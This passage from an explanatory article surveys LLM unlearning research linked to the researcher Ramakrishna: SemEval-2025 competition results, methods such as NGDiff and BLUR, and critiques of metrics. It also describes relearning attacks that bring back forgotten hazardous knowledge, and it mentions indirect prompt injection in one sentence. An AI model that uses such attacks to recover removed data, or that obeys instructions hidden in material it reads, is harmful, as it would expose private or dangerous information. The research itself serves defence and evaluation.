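ZJUKLAB's score of 0.487 is the average, before rounding, of its task aggregate (0.944), MIA score (0.048) and MMLU score (0.471). It beat the winner, AILS-NTUA, on both the task aggregate and MMLU, so AILS-NTUA's lead came entirely from the MIA score. Ramakrishna and colleagues wrote that the winning system "excels across all three metrics", which is generous, because the model scored only 0.493 when asked to continue stories it was supposed to remember, although it had started with perfect recall.

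The organisers' more detailed results appear to have swapped YNU and ZJUKLAB. The 12 scores listed for YNU have a harmonic mean of 0.944, which is ZJUKLAB's task aggregate, and those listed for ZJUKLAB have a harmonic mean of 0.834, which is YNU's. The organisers' remark that YNU did almost perfectly on the invented biographies therefore probably applies to ZJUKLAB.

Agrawal and Huang, who competed as team SHA256 from Texas A&M University, had the highest score. To find the layers where OLMo stores facts about people, they scrambled a person's name inside the model, which made it give the wrong answer. They then restored the original signals at one layer after another to see where the right answer came back. This pointed to the first few layers, so they confined the unlearning to those.

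The method removed the forget set very well, but the model's MMLU score fell to 0.275, close to guessing. The organisers accepted only models that scored above 0.371, three-quarters of the original 0.494, so they disqualified the entry. Agrawal and Huang thought their program had probably overfitted to the larger private dataset. In their own trials on the public data, the model still scored 0.410 on MMLU after they trained the same layers.

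The competition needed such a limit because the final score gives general ability so little weight. Without it, plain gradient ascent, which leaves a model unable to answer anything, would have beaten the fourth-place team. The limit probably also explains why *NeuroReset*, by Bhavankar, Sevalia and colleagues, reports a final score of 0.420 and an honorary mention but no place in the top five.

The smaller model had no such limit because its MMLU score was close to guessing from the start. AILS-NTUA won again with 0.688, and SHA256 came second with 0.652. Agrawal and Huang presented the second place as evidence that their method preserves general ability, because the model kept 88% of its original MMLU score. But its MMLU score of 0.243 is slightly below what guessing would give, so it's hard to conclude anything from that percentage.

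The fifth-placed team replaced −L(F) with 1/L(F), which shrinks towards zero as the model forgets and so avoids the runaway training of gradient ascent. Sun and Li (2025), in *iShumei-Chinchunmei at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, tested it in many combinations on the smaller model, using the public data. A version with no training on the retain set reached a final score of 0.547, but they discarded it because it damaged the MMLU score. Their preferred version scored 0.421, but they found it only after the deadline because they had limited computing power. The version they entered got an MIA score of 0.

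### ZJUKLAB's low MIA score

The ZJUKLAB team, mostly from Zhejiang University, had expected a much better result. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes training two models with different settings, one that forgot too much and one that forgot too little, and merging them. The merge drops the smallest changes that training made to each model, and where the two models changed a parameter in opposite directions, it keeps only the dominant direction. On the public data, the first model had an AUC of 0.022, the second 0.818, and the merged model an almost ideal 0.501. The merged model's final score was 0.806 on that data, compared with 0.487 in the competition.

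The balance was probably fragile. Four other ways of merging the same two models scored between 0.244 and 0.561 on the public data, so a score of 0.501 depended on getting the details of the merge right for that dataset.

Ramakrishna and colleagues took the low MIA score to mean that the model still held some of the information. The formula can't establish this, because a score of 0.048 could come from an AUC of either 0.976 or 0.024. The lower AUC seems more likely, because ZJUKLAB's competition entry had almost the same task aggregate and MIA score as the team's own over-forgetting model, which suggests that the entry had also unlearned the forget set too strongly. An attacker could still identify the documents, but the remedy would be to unlearn less.

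### Is the task solved?

The organisers concluded in their paper that balancing forgetting with general ability "remains a challenging and open task". The winning model's MMLU score had fallen from 0.494 to 0.443, a loss of about a fifth of its advantage over random guessing, and it reportedly produced garbage in response to some prompts. Other teams preserved general ability better but did worse on forgetting or on the MIA score. In the final LUME paper, Ramakrishna and colleagues were a little more positive, calling the benchmark solvable with considerable room for improvement.

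Xu and colleagues doubted that the metrics could measure successful unlearning at all, and used their own model as evidence. When asked for the email address of a person in the forget set, it answered with an endless string of sixes, and it did the same when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. On 50 such common-knowledge questions, its accuracy was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original model. Yet its MMLU score was 0.480 and its MIA score was nearly perfect. The MMLU score may not have reflected the damage because choosing among four given answers is easier than producing one.

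They also objected to the other tests. ROUGE-L measures overlap in wording, so a long, differently worded reply could reveal an email address that would still count as forgotten. They ran the attack on an OLMo model without the extra training and got an AUC of 0.46 instead of 0.5, which suggests that the two groups of biographies differ slightly to begin with. By the organisers' formula, that model would get an MIA score of 0.92, lower than the score of ZJUKLAB's damaged model.

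The regurgitation test has a similar problem. The model trained only on the retain set scored about 0.2 when continuing forget-set documents, because any sensible continuation will repeat some names and common words. Subtracting that from 1 gives 0.8. The winning model got between 0.96 and 0.99, so its continuations resembled the originals less than those of a model without the extra training on them. This raises the score, although it is a sign of damage.

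Ramakrishna and colleagues acknowledged several other limits. They used small models because most entrants had little computing power, but larger models tend to memorise more. Stories written by a language model may carry its biases. The benchmark covers only the removal of documents, and they suggested extending it to the removal of abilities, such as writing code in a particular language.

They also noted that researchers outside the field of language models usually judge unlearning by comparing the result with a model retrained without the unwanted data. They considered this often impractical for language models, because it would mean repeating all of the original training. The invented documents don't require that, because OLMo wasn't trained on them until the organisers' own extra training. Their retain-only model is therefore already the right comparison, and a future competition could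 score entries by how closely they match it.

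## Unlearning methods with university co-authors, and employment since 2025

The standard methods that Ramakrishna's team ran on LUME either ruined the model or failed to remove much of the forget set. In 2024 and 2025 Ramakrishna also worked on methods meant to do better, mostly with co-authors of LUME. Among them, Zhiqi Bu and Bhanukiran Vinzamuri worked at Amazon. Kai-Wei Chang of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), Volkan Cevher of EPFL in Switzerland and Mingyi Hong of the University of Minnesota were professors and also Amazon Scholars. Yixin Wan was at both UCLA and Amazon. Sijia Liu, of Michigan State University and IBM Research, was not a co-author of LUME but worked on two of the methods.

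Ramakrishna was not the first author of any of these papers. In machine learning, the first author usually does most of the work, so most of the credit for the methods belongs to others.

### Balancing forgetting and retention

Gradient difference, one of the methods that failed on LUME, combines the losses on the forget set and the retain set. Each loss has a gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest and how steeply it rises. If one gradient is much larger than the other, it determines nearly the whole update.

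Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, divided each gradient by its length. Ramakrishna was fourth of the seven authors. They called the method NGDiff, for normalised gradient difference:

update direction = g_R/‖g_R‖ − g_F/‖g_F‖

Here g_R and g_F are the gradients of the loss on the retain set and the forget set, and each update moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the difference. For a model with two parameters, suppose g_R = (1, 0) and g_F = (6, 8), which has length 10. The plain difference is (−5, −8), and a step opposite to it makes the model worse on the retain set. The normalised difference is (1, 0) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.8), and a small step opposite to it improves the model on the retain set while still making it worse on the forget set. Bu and colleagues proved that the normalised difference has both effects for any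 small enough step, unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction.

On one small model, unlearning with a fixed step size failed to remove the forget set, and a step ten times larger halved the model's score on the retain set. NGDiff therefore adjusts the step size during unlearning. Every ten updates, it measures the retain loss at the current parameters and slightly ahead of and behind them, fits a parabola through the three points, and aims for the curve's lowest point.

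The team tested NGDiff on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, NGDiff cut the model's reproduction of forget-set answers from 1.000 to 0.002, and the model still scored 0.724 on the retain set. Plain gradient difference reduced reproduction equally well but left a retain-set score of only 0.324. On Falcon-1B, a simpler method that balances the two losses had a higher retain-set score than NGDiff, 0.521 against 0.428, and reduced reproduction nearly as well, although the team called NGDiff's performance superior on every model.

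Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, argued that balance is the wrong goal. Ramakrishna was fifth of the nine authors. If the law requires a company to remove somebody's data, they reasoned, forgetting has to come first, and the model should keep whatever else it can. They wrote this as a problem with two levels:

minimise r(θ) among all θ that minimise f(θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters, r is the retain loss, and f is a forget loss that falls as the model forgets. Most other methods minimise a weighted sum of f and r.

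To show the difference, the team used a toy example with f(θ) = |θ − 1| + |θ + 1| and r(θ) = (θ − 2)². Any θ from −1 to 1 minimises f, and of these, θ = 1 gives the lowest r. The example is weaker than they suggested, because minimising the weighted sum r + λf also gives θ = 1 whenever λ is at least 1. Their evidence from real training is stronger. With negative preference optimisation, the gentlest of the LUME baselines, the two gradients conflicted for most of the run, and the updates kept switching between favouring forgetting and retention.

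BLUR avoids the switching with this update direction, where ∇f and ∇r are the two gradients and γ sets the strength of the forgetting:

u = γ∇f + ∇r − (∇f·∇r / ‖∇f‖²)∇f

The last term removes the part of the retain gradient that lies along the forget gradient. If ∇f = (2, 0) and ∇r = (−1, 3), the fraction is −2/4 = −0.5, and subtracting −0.5 × (2, 0) from ∇r leaves (0, 3). This result is at right angles to ∇f, so a small step along it hardly affects forgetting.

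The team compared the methods on BBC news articles from the MUSE benchmark, again with Llama 2.

| Model | Verbatim recall of forget set | Knowledge of forget set | Knowledge of retain set | Privacy leakage (ideal is 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0 | 43.9 | 37.5 | 109.4 |
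| NGDiff | 0 | 35.7 | 41.8 | 109.5 |
| BLUR | 0 | 29.0 | 46.7 | 109.5 |

BLUR preserved the most knowledge of the retain set. But its privacy leakage, measured with a membership inference attack, is as far from zero as before unlearning, though in the opposite direction. An attacker could therefore still identify the removed articles, as was probably true of ZJUKLAB's competition entry. Reisizadeh and colleagues wrote that BLUR consistently beat the other methods across tasks, models and metrics, which is too strong given the privacy leakage results.

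BLUR did better on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The team combined BLUR with RMU, an existing method that pushes a model's internal signals for hazardous text towards a random direction. Accuracy on the biology questions fell to 26.9%, close to guessing, compared with 31.2% for RMU alone. Both had practically the same MMLU score.

### Choosing what to change

Most unlearning methods treat every word of a document alike, so removing a biography from a model also makes it worse at using common words such as "that" and "she". In *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) proposed unlearning only the tokens (words or pieces of words) that carry information found nowhere else. Ramakrishna was second of the five authors, his highest position on any of these papers, and Rahul Gupta was last.

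The method uses two assistant models, one trained on all the data and one on the retain set alone. It selects a token t for unlearning if

|p₁(t) − p₂(t)| > γ

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two assistants give the token after the words before it, and γ is a threshold. Suppose a document gives an invented person's birthplace as Lisbon. The assistant that has read the document might give "Lisbon" a probability of 0.9 and the other assistant 0.02, so the method selects it. Both assistants would find "born in" about equally likely, so the difference is small.

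The method then unlearns each selected token and the two tokens on either side to remove the whole phrase. Taken literally, however, the published pseudocode drops the two following tokens again unless the rule also selects them.

The best results came from very simple assistants, which only count short sequences of words and need about 20 megabytes of memory.

The gains were small, though Wan and colleagues described them as remarkable. On the MUSE news articles, selective unlearning scored 0.20 on the retain set, compared with 0.17 for plain gradient difference and 0.55 for the original model. Three other baselines scored higher, at 0.25 to 0.30, but forgot far less. On TOFU, selective unlearning did better than gradient difference on the retain set but worse on questions about real authors and general facts.

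Later researchers have kept the idea but changed how they choose the tokens. In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026) used the model's uncertainty about the next token, which tends to be higher before informative words, so they needed no assistants. In *Learning What to Forget* (2026), the model learns a weight for each token during unlearning, guided by where forgetting conflicts with retention. The paper's introduction describes reliable unlearning as "far from solved".

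In their study of toxic text, Das and colleagues, with Ramakrishna fourth of nine authors, looked for the right layers to change rather than the right words. They collected 1,298 harmless-looking prompts that led GPT-2 XL, a much older and weaker model than today's, to produce toxic text. They then used the same kind of tracing as team SHA256 in the competition, but scrambled the most toxic phrase in each prompt instead of a person's name. The first six layers had the most influence.

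Tracing was a poor guide to which layers to edit. Rewriting several of the traced layers to make the model give a stock refusal reduced toxic responses from 62.86% to 53.42%. Rewriting randomly chosen layers reduced them to 28.61%, with almost the same loss in the model's ability to predict text, although its responses were less coherent.

Tracing was more useful when the team deleted the toxic continuation without teaching the model a replacement. On 100 prompts, deletion in the traced layers left 22.25% of responses toxic, compared with 19.41% for random early layers, but it damaged the model's predictions less.

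### Whether the forgetting lasts

All of these tests examine a model right after unlearning, but anyone who has its parameters can train it further. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, tried to prevent forgotten material from returning in this way. Ramakrishna was fourth of the six authors, and the paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Their defence adapts sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique that researchers developed to help models handle new data:

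minimise over θ: [the largest f(θ + δ) for any δ no longer than ρ] + λr(θ)

Here δ is an attacker's change to the parameters, and ρ limits its size. At each update, the method moves the parameters a distance ρ in the direction that undoes the forgetting fastest. It then computes the correction that would restore the forgetting from there and applies it to the original parameters. Over many updates, the parameters settle where small changes in any direction have little effect on what the model has forgotten.

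The team tested this on the WMDP biology questions, using negative preference optimisation with and without the defence. The table shows the share of questions the model got wrong after one pass of training on a few forgotten examples. Guessing would get 75% wrong.

| Forgotten examples used | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 74% |
| 20 | 57% | 70% |
| 40 | 39% | 50% |
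| 60 | 37% | 45% |

Without the defence, 60 examples brought the model almost back to where it had started. The defence clearly slows the attack but doesn't stop it, as the formula would suggest, since a real attacker doesn't have to stay within ρ. The defence lowered the MMLU score by only 0.02, though unlearning had already lowered it considerably. The defence also protected the model against prompts designed to extract the forgotten knowledge.

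Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem more broadly in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. (This is not the Xu on the ZJUKLAB team.) They applied common unlearning methods to several models, then briefly retrained the models to see what they would recover. After a single round of unlearning, this retraining usually restored accuracy on the forget set almost to its original level.

That result alone is not conclusive, because retraining on the forget set could also teach the text to a model that had never seen it. A harsher experiment gives better evidence. In it, 100 rounds of gradient ascent cut one model's accuracy from 78.9% to 9.1% on the forget set and from 65.5% to 6.2% on the retain set. Retraining on the forget set restored accuracy to 80.0% there and to 65.0% on the retain set. The model can't have relearned the retain set from the forget set, which contains none of the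 same documents, so most of its ability on the retain set must have survived in a form it couldn't use.

A higher learning rate made the damage permanent but left the model useless. Xu and colleagues found that one method, gradient difference combined with WAGLE, seemed to make a model forget permanently without destroying it. WAGLE, developed by Jinghan Jia, Sijia Liu and others, changes only the most influential parameters. In one test, the combination cut forget-set accuracy from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. But the model also lost 14 percentage points on the retain set, and this retraining was milder because it used none of the forgotten documents. The team tested the standard methods that NGDiff, BLUR and the others build on, not those newer methods.

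A model can also output forgotten material without retraining. Benchmarks usually have a model pick the most likely next token every time, whereas chatbots choose at random among likely tokens, so the same question can get different answers. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured the effect of repeating a question. Ramakrishna was not an author, but Hong and Liu were, and the first author, Hadi Reisizadeh, had also led BLUR.

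Their measure is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. If each answer either leaks or doesn't, and c of n sampled answers leak, the estimate is

leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The team sampled 200 answers to each question. If only 2 of the 200 leak, a single answer has a 1% chance of leaking, but the chance that at least one of 128 does is 87%.

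On TOFU, BLUR's leakage rose from 0.109 with one answer to 0.552 with 128. The team concluded that current methods provide only an "illusion" of forgetting. However, a model retrained without the forget set scored higher, rising from 0.169 to 0.622. It had never seen the answers, so it must have been guessing, and many guesses will be right in 128 attempts. In one example from the news articles, the retrained model was asked which bus route would replace the 666 to Hel, in Poland, and one of its 64 answers was the correct 669. BLUR's result on TOFU therefore doesn't show that the model remembered anything.

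The same comparison raises a doubt about RULE, the team's proposed remedy. RULE samples many answers during unlearning, adds the leaking answers to the forget set and trains again. This reduced leakage on TOFU to 0.041 with 128 answers, far below the retrained model's level. That may be useful if the aim is to keep a fact from ever appearing, but it goes well beyond making the model behave as if it had never seen the data.

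### Employment since 2025

Ramakrishna was still at Amazon when most of these papers came out in 2025, the same year as the EMNLP ethics role. Other work from this period includes a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, and a paper on using AI agents to create training data for reasoning about safety policies.

The evidence for Ramakrishna's later move to Meta is the ACL workshop's list of organisers. An automatically generated profile from April 2026 lists the employer as Meta Superintelligence Labs specifically, but this is unconfirmed. In June 2026 Ramakrishna's public description of the job still named Amazon, but it was probably out of date, since the latest news beside it was from 2025.
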